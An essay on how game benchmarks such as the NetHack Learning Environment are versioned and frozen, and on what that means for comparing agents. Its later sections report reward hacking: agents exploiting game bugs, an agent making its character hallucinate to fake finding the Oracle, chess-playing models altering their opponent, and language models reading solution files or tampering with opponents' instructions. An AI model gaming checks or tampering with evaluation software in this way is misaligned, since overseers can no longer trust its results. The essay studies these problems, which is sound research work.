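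The new name distinguishes the two benchmarks, but researchers still have to report the StarCraft II build. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (November 2025) used 4.10 for its experiments on both benchmarks, so its SMAC results come from a different build than the 2019 paper's.

### Patches during the Dota 2 project

OpenAI's system OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, and beat the world champions, Team OG, on 13 April 2019. The game's publisher, Valve, regularly changes its rules, characters and map, and OpenAI could not stay on one version. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to play the latest version to face human players.

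Training ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time, the team moved to Valve's version 7.19 on 17 August, 7.20 on 20 December and 7.21 on 5 April, eight days before the match against OG. All three updates added new items or abilities, and 7.20 also changed the map and gave characters an extra item slot. The team could not restart each time because training a strong agent took months. They estimated that restarting after each of about twenty major changes, including their own, would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40.

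Instead they used a technique they called surgery. When a change gave the agent new information, they enlarged the neural network and set the new connections to zero, so that the network at first made the same decisions as before. The agent then gradually learned to use the new inputs during training. Where possible they also phased in new rules, gradually raising the share of practice games that used them from none to all. If the agent's skill dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly.

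Upgrading to a new version of Dota 2 was fairly easy because the old agent played it well enough to adapt as it continued training. This suggests that a patch had a modest effect on an agent that could keep learning. A bot like BotHack cannot adapt this way because its rules change only when a programmer edits them.

To track progress, the team had agents from every stage of training play on the final version, 7.21d, and rated them on a common scale, where a difference of about 8.3 points means that the stronger agent wins roughly 80% of games. Using one version removes the version effect from the gap between two agents, as the formula requires. But Berner and colleagues warn that this comparison is biased against the earlier agents, which had trained on earlier versions. The rating curve bends at around the time of the move to 7.20, and they think the upgrade contributed to the bend, along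 with a new action they gave the agent. An early agent's rating is therefore a fair measure of how it plays 7.21d, but it probably understates how well the agent played the version it trained on.

Retraining removes this bias but takes time and computing power. After the match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, entirely on the final game version and design. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The patches cannot account for all of that difference, because OpenAI Five's network, observations and training settings had also changed during training. But a learning method can look much weaker when researchers test an agent trained through many changes than when they train a new one on the version being tested.

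## What does the NetHack Learning Environment freeze, and has the freeze held?

OpenAI had to follow Valve's updates because its agent was going to face human champions, who played the latest version. NetHack researchers mostly compare programs with each other, so they could choose one release and stay on it. The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE), a project led from Facebook AI Research, did this in 2020.

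### What NLE fixed in 2020

Küttler and colleagues built NLE on NetHack 3.6.6, then the latest release, and left its rules unchanged. An earlier research environment, gym_nethack, was based on NetHack 3.6.0 but removed boulders, traps, locked doors and the need to identify items. Küttler and colleagues objected that these heavy changes brought the game closer to Rogue, its simpler predecessor, and tied the environment to one version of NetHack.

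NLE's own additions to the source code give researchers control over the seeds of the random number generator and pass the game's internal state to a Python program, so an agent doesn't have to interpret a terminal screen as TAEB and BotHack did. At each step the agent receives a grid of 21 by 79 numbers, one for each square of the map. Each number identifies one of about 6,000 things that can appear there, such as a particular kind of monster. BotHack needed the game's look command to tell a dwarf king from a mind flayer, but in NLE the two have different numbers. The agent also receives the latest message, its inventory and 25 numbers about the character, including hit points, hunger and score.

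NLE also turned off "bones files". NetHack sometimes saves the level where a character died, and a later character can then find the dead character's remains and ghost there. With the files off, one agent's death cannot affect another agent's game.

On a laptop, NLE ran 14,400 steps per second with a program pressing random keys, compared with 900 for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The team trained each of its first agents for a billion steps. At those laptop speeds, a billion steps would take about 19 hours in a single copy of NLE and almost 13 days in the Atari game.

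### The test protocol

NLE came with seven tasks, from finding a staircase to reaching the Oracle. For comparing agents, Küttler and colleagues recommended the task in which the agent tries to raise NetHack's own score. They asked researchers to publish certain details with every result:

- the character's role, race, alignment and gender
- all the game options in use, such as whether the character picks up items automatically
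- the actions available to the agent, and any sequences that the programmers had written in advance, such as engraving "Elbereth"
- the number of different seeds used in training

The result should be the average score over 1,000 games, on random seeds that the agent has never played. Unseen seeds matter because an agent can memorise the dungeons it trains on. To measure this, the team trained agents on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 others. Agents trained on few seeds did well on those and poorly on new ones, but the gap was narrow for agents trained on at least 1,000 seeds.

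Playing 1,000 games also makes the average precise. Its uncertainty is about 3% of the typical variation from game to game, compared with 45% for five games.

The protocol puts no limits on training. During a test, it forbids reloading an earlier point in the game or manipulating the random numbers.

Küttler and colleagues also defined solving NLE as winning ten games in a row, without retries, on unseen seeds and with a random role, race, alignment and gender each time. An agent that wins half its games has one chance in 1,024 of doing this, and an agent would need to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance. By October 2020, the longest human winning streak on NAO in the 3.6 releases was 61 games, though not necessarily with random characters.

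The team expected this goal to stay out of reach of machine learning for the foreseeable future. Their own agents were very far from it. The one playing a human monk averaged 748 points, and the one playing a Tourist averaged 11.

### Why controllable seeds need a rule

Researchers need control over the seeds to repeat a test. They can give two agents the same 1,000 starting dungeons, or replay one game to find out why the character died. The games still diverge once the agents choose different moves.

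The same control removes the secrecy that protected games on NAO. SWAGGINZZZ's team had to build a 100 GB table to discover the server's seed, but in NLE the researcher's own program can set the seed and read or change it during the game. A researcher who runs both the agent and the game could therefore start a second copy with the same seed, try out moves there, and repeat only the successful ones in the real test. The stronger generator that NetHack adopted in 3.6.2 does not prevent this, because the researcher already knows the seed.

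Küttler and colleagues wrote that SWAGGINZZZ's manipulations "are no longer possible" in recent versions of NetHack. That may or may not be true on a public server, but it is not true inside NLE, where the only safeguard is the protocol's rule against manipulation. When researchers test their agents on their own machines, the rule depends on their honesty and care.

One NLE setting subtracts 0.001 from the agent's reward whenever an action takes no game time, such as walking into a wall. SWAGGINZZZ walked into walls to skip unfavourable random numbers. The penalty is too small to deter this, since an agent would lose only one point of reward for 1,000 bumps, and it does not change NetHack's own score. It also applies to moving through menus, so the designers probably meant it to discourage wasted steps.

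### The 2021 competition as a freeze in practice

The organisers of the 2021 contest added a task called "challenge" to NLE. It gave agents 113 keys, up from 23 in the earlier score task, and showed them everything a human player sees, including the raw text of the terminal. It also rotated the character between games.

Hambro and colleagues released the task in NLE 0.7.0, made minor bug fixes during the first month, and then froze the environment at 0.7.3, which they used for every evaluation. The freeze covered the wrapper and the organisers' settings as well as the game. The organisers ran the game and the agent in separate containers, so entrants could not look up the seed or run the official game twice, and the ban on manipulation did not depend on trusting them.

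The contest lasted 144 days and drew 483 registrations and 631 submissions. From June to October, the organisers tested each submission on 512 games, with a two-hour limit. The best entries then advanced to a final phase, in which each team could submit three times and each submission played 4,096 games over a day.

AutoAscend won with a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Symbolic bots took the first three places overall, and their best single game scored five times as high as the best neural game. Neural agents had still improved, with the best entry's median almost five times that of the 2020 baseline.

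The threefold lead probably understates the advantage of hand-written rules. The best neural entry, from team RAPH, used a neural network only to fight monsters and hand-written rules for everything else, including exploring, eating and deciding when to fight. KakaoBrain's entry, which learned from scratch, finished behind RAPH's, even though the team trained each network for 10 billion steps and trained separate networks for five of the weaker roles.

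AutoAscend is organised as a set of strategies that can interrupt each other. If a monster appears while the character is exploring, the combat strategy takes over, and emergency healing can interrupt combat. The bot also groups keystrokes into larger actions, because throwing a dagger, for example, takes three keys (command, item and direction) and the meaning of each key depends on the keys before it. Its developers found that a few rules about food brought a significant improvement, especially for roles that fight badly. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none, it eats its rations when hungry, and it prays only when it is fainting and at least 500 turns have passed since its last prayer.

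According to Hambro and colleagues, such strategies were easy to program but hard for neural agents to discover through trial and error, because useful rewards are rare and come long after the actions that earned them. Even so, the organisers considered 5,300 points only just above a beginner's score.

The contest used NetHack 3.6.6, the release that Küttler and colleagues had chosen, but it ranked entries by median, while their 2020 protocol uses an average over 1,000 games. Readers therefore can't compare the two sets of results directly.

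### Agents since 2021

AutoAscend's result remained useful because the game stayed the same, and the bot's games also became training data. Version 0.9.0 of NLE added the NetHack Learning Dataset, a large collection of recorded games, some from NLE and others from people playing on NAO. Neural agents that learned from AutoAscend's games came closer to its performance but did not match it.

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that many agents cannot use much of the game because the wrapper limits what they can see and do. For example, NetHack opens a menu when a character picks something up from a pile, but many agents never receive the menu's contents and may press keys in it without knowing it is open. The researchers gave an agent the menu's text and a simple way to choose an option, then tested it in a small custom level with two gems, one of them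 named "pick me up". The agent learned to take only that one. With this and several similar changes, their agent made modest gains in the full game.

They also replaced the score with a count of the squares the agent sees for the first time. New monsters keep arriving, so an agent can raise its score forever without leaving the early levels, but the number of squares to discover is limited. They judged that agents trained this way went significantly deeper. In 2020, however, Küttler and colleagues found that monks trained to explore and monks trained on score both reached about the fifth level on average. The new reward may help only when the agent has a better interface.

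Researchers who study language models have mostly used other measures. BALROG, a benchmark that tests these models on games, scores each game by the deepest dungeon level or highest experience level reached. It uses records of human games to estimate the percentage chance that a player at that stage will win, and a win counts as 100%. In the results on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average, 1.57% ± 0.40, over only five seeds. The best single game, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, ended on dungeon level 3.

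Newer models do better, but their scores depend heavily on the wrapper. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) compares 14 language models that play either with single keystrokes or with skills, pieces of code that can carry out many keystrokes at once. GPT-5 averaged 1,279 points and dungeon level 5.7 with skills, compared with 233 points and level 1.5 with keystrokes. When it could use both, it averaged 923 points. Changing only how the model acted therefore raised its score more than fivefold, a larger effect than the gap between the best symbolic and neural bots in 2021.

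GPT-5's best average score is about a quarter of AutoAscend's median. The real gap is probably wider, because NetHack scores are heavily skewed, with a few very high scores pulling up the average. GPT-5's median is probably below 1,279, and AutoAscend's average is probably above 5,300. A precise comparison would require both to play the same characters on the same release.

These tests are small because the games are expensive. GPT-5 played 32 games under each condition, and the other models played 64. Each GPT-5 game cost about $6 with skills and $50 with keystrokes, so running 1,000 games, as in the 2020 protocol, would cost around $6,400 or $50,000 respectively. By contrast, the 2021 organisers ran 4,096 games for each final submission within a day.

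Some researchers respond to the variation between games by reporting the best of several attempts. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which gives agents a memory that they can search with code, recommends this. Its NetHack tests compare the new agent with BALROG's official one and a third agent with built-in pathfinding, all using the same language models. The comparison is fair within the study, but a best-of-several score rises with the number of attempts even if the agent never improves. For example, AutoAscend passed 30,000 points, nearly six times its overall median, in one in twenty of its Valkyrie games, so the best of twenty such games would have about a 64% chance of passing that score.

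### The wins of 2026

Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, playing a dwarven Valkyrie for 37,140 turns. This may be the first time a language model has won NetHack. In January, Kenny had written a detailed harness, the code that connects a model to the game, but several models had struggled with it. This time Kenny wrote no code, and Astra built its own harness, with helper programs for tedious jobs and files for its notes. It came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third.

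Astra played release 3.6.7 on the public server Hardfought, not in NLE. Kenny describes the run as "open book, including the source". The 2020 protocol allows this because it restricts reloading and random numbers but not knowledge. Hambro and colleagues had suggested that future contests encourage teams to use NetHackWiki and the game's source code.

The win shows that a language model can get through the whole game, which no bot in the 2021 contest came close to doing. But one win in three games is compatible with a wide range of win rates, and Valkyrie is one of the easier roles. If Astra won a third of its games, its chance of winning ten in a row would be one in 59,049.

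In November, the software-testing company Antithesis reported much more reliable wins in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026). The company says its system finds a way to win on nearly 80% of seeds within five minutes, usually in less than two. It describes the earlier wins by bots and AI models as narrow escapes that depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles.

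Antithesis and Astra did different things, however. Antithesis's product tests software by exploring the many states a program can reach, and here it searched for a series of moves that ends in a win, whereas a character in an ordinary game gets one attempt at each decision. This is close to what SWAGGINZZZ did with its duplicates of the game, and it would break NLE's rule against returning to earlier points during a test. Even without that rule, a program that wins 80% of games has only about one chance in nine of winning ten in a row. Antithesis's result is good evidence that most seeds can be won, so under the ten-win standard, bad luck with the dungeon is seldom a complete excuse for losing.

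| Agent or program | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend, 2021 | NLE 0.7.3, changing characters, 4,096 games | Median score 5,300 |
| o1-preview in BALROG | NLE, 5 seeds | Average progress 1.57% |
| GPT-5 with skills, 2026 | 32 games | Average score 1,279 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | NetHack 3.6.7 on a public server, one character, 3 games | One win |
| Antithesis, 2026 | Search of up to five minutes per seed | A way to win on nearly 80% of seeds |

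No two rows use the same measure and the same conditions. The differences come mostly from the number of games, the help each agent received, and the choice to count points, progress or wins, rather than from NetHack's rules.

### A newer NetHack under the same name

The game inside NLE has also changed slightly. Meta, formerly Facebook, archived the original repository on 6 May 2024, and other maintainers continued the project in a new one. NLE's *Releases* lists two important changes in version 1.0.0. The maintainers replaced Gym with Gymnasium, so researchers had to adapt their old code, and they moved from NetHack 3.6.6 to 3.6.7. A note for the trial version reads "Use Nethack 3.6.7", while the final one reads "Nethack 3.6.7 patch only", so the maintainers probably applied the differences between 3.6.6 and 3.6.7 to their existing copy of the game.

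Those differences are small. The NetHack DevTeam (2023) released 3.6.7 mainly to fix a security flaw in which an invalid colour setting for the status lines could corrupt memory. The few other fixes include changes to how the game formats corpse names and counts characters in an engraving. The engraving fix could conceivably affect agents that write "Elbereth", but a large effect on scores is unlikely. Running AutoAscend for 4,096 games on each release would measure the effect.

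Researchers cannot detect the change from the task name, because the score task is still called NetHackScore-v0 in the current package, NLE 1.3.0. Keeping v0 was reasonable if NetHack 3.6.7 plays the same as 3.6.6, but it means that only the NLE release number reliably identifies the game version.

Papers and projects do not always give that number. Hambro and colleagues gave the versions of both NLE and NetHack, and Kenny gave NetHack's. ICLR Blogposts' critique of NLE gives neither. It also states that no program has ever won the game, although BotHack won in 2015. MiniHack is a tool for building small custom levels on top of NLE, and the *NetHack* page of its documentation still describes the environment as using NetHack 3.6.6. That is correct only for older copies of NLE.

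Citing the 2020 paper does not identify the NetHack release either. The maintainers ask users of version 1.3.0 of the environment to cite that paper, which describes NetHack 3.6.6, but version 1.3.0 contains NetHack 3.6.7. Two teams could cite the same paper, use the same task name and play different releases.

Other projects have kept the game and dropped parts of the protocol. EnvCommons' *NetHack* offers NLE as a training environment with 1,000 tasks, one for each seed from 0 to 999, and 121 possible keys. All the tasks are for training. EnvCommons says a separate test set is unnecessary because the dungeons do not differ in structure. But unseen seeds are meant to catch memorisation, which can happen even if every dungeon follows the same rules. The 2020 experiments suggest that training on 1,000 seeds allows little memorisation, at least with the small networks of the time. A much larger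 model that plays each seed many times might remember more. Later tests of such a model should avoid seeds 0 to 999, which researchers might otherwise choose first for convenience.

### NetHack 5.0

NLE does not include NetHack 5.0.0, the largest change to the game. The DevTeam released it a week after NLE 1.3.0, which dates from 25 April 2026. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues planned to support this release, then known as 3.7, because its themed rooms would make levels more varied and its support for the scripting language Lua would let researchers build their own tasks more easily.

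If the maintainers stay on 3.6.7, AutoAscend's 5,300 points remain a useful reference. If they switch versions, someone will have to run AutoAscend again, and probably repair it first, because it reads the game's messages and menus, and some of their wording has changed. The maintainers could offer both versions under different names, as Gymnasium does with its robot tasks, but would then have to maintain two copies.

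Staying on NetHack 3.6 has a drawback that NLE's designers raised as an objection to gym_nethack. Players move to new releases, so recordings of human games gradually stop matching a research environment tied to an old one. NLE now has the same problem. NAO already has a leaderboard for 5.0, and every game recorded there follows rules that an agent in NLE will not meet. BALROG's progress measure also relies on human games, so it will describe 3.6 well and 5.0 less and less well.

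Language models create a problem that did not exist in 2020, because they learn about NetHack from what people write about it. As players update their guides for 5.0, models will probably learn rules that are false in NLE. For example, picking up the Amulet grants a wish in 5.0 but not in 3.6.7, so a model that relied on this rule in 3.6.7 would plan around a wish it would not get. An agent can check the rules if it can read the source code of the release it is playing, as Astra could.

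## Does freezing a game stop agents from exploiting it?

Freezing a game does not stop agents from exploiting it. Freezing makes results comparable because every agent plays by the same rules, but it also preserves the flaws in the chosen release and its scoring. The organisers of the 2021 contest froze the environment and ran each bot in a container separate from the game. Many teams still found ways to raise their scores without getting closer to winning.

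### Score-seeking in the 2021 contest

The contest ranked entries by median score, since none of them won the game, and limited their time. In the final phase, a submission that played its games one at a time had about 21 seconds per game, so ending a good game early left more time for the rest.

Hambro and colleagues looked for such tactics in the recorded games of eight finalists, four symbolic and four neural. Each team's three final submissions played up to 12,288 games in total. These are the results for the three best entries of each kind:

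| Entry | Games that ended by quitting | Deaths from starvation | Signs of score-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend (best symbolic) | 34% | 5% | None noted |
| Second symbolic | 44% | 5% | Ended games early |
| Third symbolic | 16% | 7% | None noted |
| RAPH (best neural) | 46% | 4% | Ended games early, stayed on the first level |
| Second neural | 11% | 3% | None noted |
| Third neural | 5% or less | 6% | Stayed on the first level |

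The evidence that some entries stayed on the first level is the share of games in which each entry reached each dungeon level. Even a bot that never takes the stairs sometimes goes deeper, because characters can fall through holes or teleport by accident. The evidence that some entries ended games early is mainly the spread of scores and the length of the games. Quitting is weak evidence by itself, since AutoAscend quit a third of its games and Hambro and colleagues did not list it among the entries that ended games early.

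Hunger is also weak evidence. Hambro and colleagues suggest that bots starved because they did not explore enough to find food, but AutoAscend's eating rules are at least as likely an explanation for its hunger. Its developers made it pray for food only when the character was already fainting, and the character fainted in 93% of its games.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, that many high-scoring agents in this contest "learned" to camp on the early levels. They describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law fits, but "learned" is misleading for at least one entry, RAPH. Hand-written rules controlled its exploration, so its programmers most likely wrote the restriction to the first level themselves. Hambro and colleagues also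 attribute the tactics to the teams.

The ranking fairly compares median scores under identical conditions, but it is a poorer guide to which bot was closest to winning. For future contests, the organisers suggested recording achievements during each game, as the Junethack tournament does with its trophies. A bot that stayed on the first level would earn few achievements.

### An achievement that an agent faked

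Achievements also have flaws, as an experiment in NLE shows. One of NLE's original tasks is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. *Motif* (2023) describes agents given an extra reward for behaviour that a language model judged to be good play. With this reward alone, the agents played somewhat like people, killing more monsters and staying alive for longer.

When the researchers combined it with the reward for finding the Oracle, an agent learned to make its character hallucinate instead. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as randomly chosen creatures. The agent survived until a monster looked like the Oracle, and the environment counted the task as complete.

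This takes many turns, because NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster. If a monster took on one of 400 equally likely appearances each turn, the agent would need about 280 turns near it for a 50% chance of seeing the Oracle. An agent would be unlikely to stay that long by accident, but training strengthens any behaviour that brings the reward.

The flaw was in the task's test for success, which relied on what the character saw; the game itself was working as its developers intended. Freezing NetHack would not have removed the flaw, and neither would holding back some seeds for testing, because hallucination works in any dungeon.

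### Learned exploits in unchanging Atari games

Atari games are an extreme case of freezing, because the original programs are decades old and still contain their bugs. Two older experiments found such bugs by accident.

In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained neural networks with an evolution strategy. Each round began with one network of about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. The program made 798 copies with small random changes, had each play one game, and combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the network for the next round, so the method rewards any change that raises the score.

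In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, networks exploited the game in two ways. One network jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed and died. The points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new life, so the network could keep repeating the trick. Another network finished the first level and then hopped about apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the platforms began to blink, the game did not move on to the next level, and the score rose to almost a million.

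The bug worked in only 8 of 30 test games, all played by the same network from slightly different starting conditions. The three training runs averaged between 5,137 and 263,242 points. The highest average is about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would produce. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that the best network played 50 times as well as the worst. The best run's median would have been low, but it would also have hidden the bug, which the researchers found by watching the games.

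The maintainers of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) fixed "termination issues in Q\*Bert" in release 0.6.0, according to the Farama Foundation. The release came out in December 2017, about two months before the paper appeared. The release notes do not describe the problem, so it may have been unrelated to the blinking platforms.

The second experiment, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, deliberately used the fact that Atari games repeat exactly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of precise moves to earn the next reward, which defeats most learning methods. Go-Explore searched the game as follows:

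1. It reduced each screen to a tiny grey picture of 11 by 8 squares and treated screens with the same picture as the same place.
2. It chose a place it had already reached and restored the game to that point.
3. It made up to 100 random moves, usually repeating the previous one.
4. It saved any new place, along with the moves that led there, and replaced an old route if the new one scored higher or was shorter.

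This phase needed no neural network. Restoring saved states instead of replaying the moves cut the computation at least tenfold. The researchers then trained a network on the best routes, starting near the end of each route and working backwards. They trained and tested it with sticky actions and a random delay at the start, so memorised moves alone would fail. The network averaged 43,763 points, against about 11,500 for the best earlier methods.

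People disagreed about whether this was fair. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that engineers usually train robots in simulators that they can reset, and that only the finished system must cope with chance. In other problems, such as learning directly in the real world, nobody can restore an earlier state. They therefore proposed two benchmarks, one with randomness only in testing and one with randomness in training as well. Küttler and colleagues objected that Go-Explore was overfitted to ALE, meaning that it relied on ALE's peculiarities, and chose NetHack partly because its dungeons change from game to game. Yet their protocol puts no limits on training and forbids reloading only during tests, as in the first benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed.

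Go-Explore also found a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse". A certain sequence of moves lets the player stay indefinitely in the last room of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The search completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues reported this and excluded those routes before training the network. Otherwise the final score would have depended largely on the bug.

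### Language-model agents since 2025

The evolution strategy and Go-Explore found bugs through millions of attempts. A language model that can read files may find one by inspecting the game's code, and it may also tamper with the software around the game. In 2025, Palisade Research asked several models to beat a stronger chess program, and some tried to delete or alter it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) names o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 among the models that tried to exploit the setup.

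Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted weaknesses in text-based games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi to measure how often this happens (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026). The models could browse a simulated set of files while they played. In some games, the files included the solution. In others, they included the game's source code, with a bug that a player could use. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or add to them. A program recorded whenever a model used one of these weaknesses, so nobody had to judge the model's intentions.

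Twelve models played runs of three consecutive games and could remember the earlier games in each run. On average, they used the bug in 34.8% of runs, read their opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the solution file in 12.7%, and tampered with the opponent's instructions in 3.8%. In separate tests, most models cheated more as the games became harder. An instruction forbidding hacking reduced the rate for every model tested, but not to zero. In ten-game runs of Wordle, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. An agent that keeps notes could therefore keep exploiting a bug in a frozen game indefinitely.

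The figures do not estimate how often a model would exploit a real game, because the researchers planted the weaknesses and made the code accessible to the models. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because each model played at most 25 runs with a planted bug. GPT-5.4's 28% and GPT-5-Codex's 40% differ by about three runs. Newer models may behave differently.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of small grid-based puzzles, concludes that reward hacking comes from capable models pursuing an imperfect measure and is not an accident of how developers trained them. The 2021 NetHack contest supports part of this, since human programmers also pursued an imperfect measure there.

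Benchmarks outside games have the same problem. The trade publication R&D World describes an audit of eight influential benchmarks for AI agents. The auditors' program scored 100% on five and about 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. They blamed poor isolation between the agent and the scoring system. The 2021 contest used separate containers to provide this isolation, which is one reason its entrants gamed the score instead of the scoring code.

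Language models can also find real bugs in NetHack, such as the crash that Thacker used to duplicate items. Triggering it required a terminal window more than 32,767 columns wide, so an agent in NLE, which only sends keystrokes, probably could not use it. But NetHack's code is public, and any bug that keystrokes can trigger stays in a frozen release.

### What a long freeze costs

Each new release makes the flaws in a frozen version easier to find, because developers usually describe the bugs they fix in a change log. Some of the fixes in NetHack 5.0 concern features that never existed in 3.6.7, the release NLE uses, but many of the others probably describe bugs that 3.6.7 still has. An agent or its programmer could find them by comparing the log with the older code.

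A long freeze also rewards detailed knowledge of one release. AutoAscend's developers calculated the damage from each blow using NetHack's code and data from the wiki. Their bot predicts how rays from wands bounce off walls, follows special rules for places like Minetown and solves the Sokoban puzzles. This is legitimate skill at NetHack 3.6 and a very useful standard for other bots. But a researcher who spends another year improving these rules may raise the score on 3.6 without learning much about how to build a bot for an unfamiliar game.

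Language models start with some of this knowledge because they have read about NetHack. Küttler and colleagues welcomed guides as a source that agents could learn from. They pointed out that guides offer only general advice and cannot lead an agent step by step to a win, because the dungeons are random. Reading a guide is therefore not cheating, but it makes results harder to interpret, since a model that plays well may be good at learning new games or may just remember many facts about this one.

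ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) takes the opposite approach, using new, hand-made games whose rules players must work out for themselves. For a fair comparison with people, ARC Prize counts only a person's first attempt at each game. But once games are public, agents can build up knowledge of them too. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the software company Agno, describes a system in which an agent can start from scratch, use notes from its own earlier games or use notes that another model wrote.

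A model may also have learned from guides to the wrong release, such as guides to 5.0 when it plays 3.6.7 in NLE. One that learned from guides to 3.4.3 might waste time on a pudding farm that produces one large glob. Its low score would then partly reflect which guides it learned from. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving every agent the official manual for the release it is playing.

### Reporting the exploit or repairing it

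Researchers can leave a bug in place and report whether each agent used it. In their benchmark, Roth and colleagues report each model's hacking rate and, separately, its win rate in games without hacking. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly reported the treasure room curse and excluded the routes that used it. Old scores remain comparable because the game has not changed, and readers learn something about how the agent behaves.

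But someone has to know about the bug and have a way to detect it. A program can check whether a model opened a particular file, but nobody could have written a check for the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* before seeing them.

The win rate without hacking can also mislead. Suppose a model would win 80% of 50 easy games and 20% of 50 hard ones without cheating, or 50% overall. If it cheats in 40 of the hard games, those games are excluded and 60 remain. It wins 42 of these, so its win rate without hacking rises to 70%. Models tend to cheat more in harder games, so this bias may be common.

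Fixing the bug removes it for every agent. If researchers then give the environment a new version name and rerun the main agents on it, the new scores can be compared with each other. This is the best remedy when a bug dominates the results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also tests hardening the environment as a defence.

However, fixing one exploit often leads to another. Dharna and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable walls but no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. After the researchers enclosed the space, the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get over the hiders' forts, and the hiders pushed ramps through the walls, out of the seekers' reach.

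Something similar happened during the development of SMAC, the StarCraft II benchmark. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemies, including their shields, which grow back. The agents let the shields recover so they could damage them again. In experiments without that reward, the agents left the area where they controlled their soldiers, and StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The designers corrected both problems.

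Repairing a bug costs more once other researchers have published results, because someone has to rerun the old agents, and 1,000 games with a language model can cost thousands of dollars. Maintainers may also repair a bug without changing the environment's name. ALE 0.7.4 corrected the signal that marks the end of a game in *Chopper Command*, but the environment's name still ended in v5. Moving to NetHack 5.0 would fix many old bugs and bring new ones, such as the crash that Thacker used.

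### Hidden tests and better measures

Testing on new seeds catches agents that have memorised particular dungeons. It also protects against luck in choosing the best agent. Suppose a team makes 50 equally good versions of a bot and tests them all on the same five games. The best-scoring version will typically beat the average by about as much as a single game's score usually varies. With 1,000 games, this false advantage shrinks to about 7% of that size. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided this bias by testing their best network a second time and reporting only the second result.

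New seeds do not stop exploits that work in every dungeon, such as staying on the first level or hallucinating the Oracle. Hidden games also change the rules. ARC Prize judged its 2025 contest on three private games, and the winning program scored 12.58%. But random search can succeed even in new games. ARC Prize admitted that some of its preview games were too easy to solve this way, and the four entries that completed the most levels were all refined forms of random search.

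Measuring efficiency can expose this. ARC Prize compares the number of actions an agent needs to complete a level with the number a person needs. An entry called Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels with 109,108 actions. Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed only 5 levels but used 11,890 actions, less than a third as many per level. Fluxonian scored higher on efficiency, 8.04% against 6.71%.

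Researchers can sometimes change the measure without running the bots again, by recalculating results from recorded games. For example, they could count how deep each bot went in the 2021 contest. But the new figures would be unfair to a bot whose programmers had kept it on the first level to suit the old rules, so a proper comparison would require new entries.

No measure rules out every exploit. Counting wins would remove any benefit from camping, but all the 2021 entrants would have tied at zero. It would also allow some exploits, since BotHack farmed puddings and SWAGGINZZZ predicted random numbers, and both won.

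| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Effect on old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bug and report its use | Known bugs that a program can detect | Bugs that nobody has noticed | They remain comparable |
| Fix the bug under a new name | That bug, for every agent | The next bug | Researchers must rerun the agents |
| Test on new seeds | Memorised dungeons and lucky choices of agent | Exploits that work in any dungeon | They remain comparable if researchers drew the old seeds in the same way |
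| Test on hidden games | Knowledge of particular games | Random search | Researchers must rerun the agents |
| Change the measure | Points earned without progress | Wins that rely on bugs | Researchers can recalculate them from recordings |

For NetHack, the combination of these remedies that takes the least work is to test agents on new seeds, publish depth and achievements beside the score, and report any known exploit that an agent used, all without changing the game. Releasing a repaired version under a new name makes sense when one flaw determines the ranking, as the treasure room curse would have done if Ecoffet and colleagues had kept the routes that used it.
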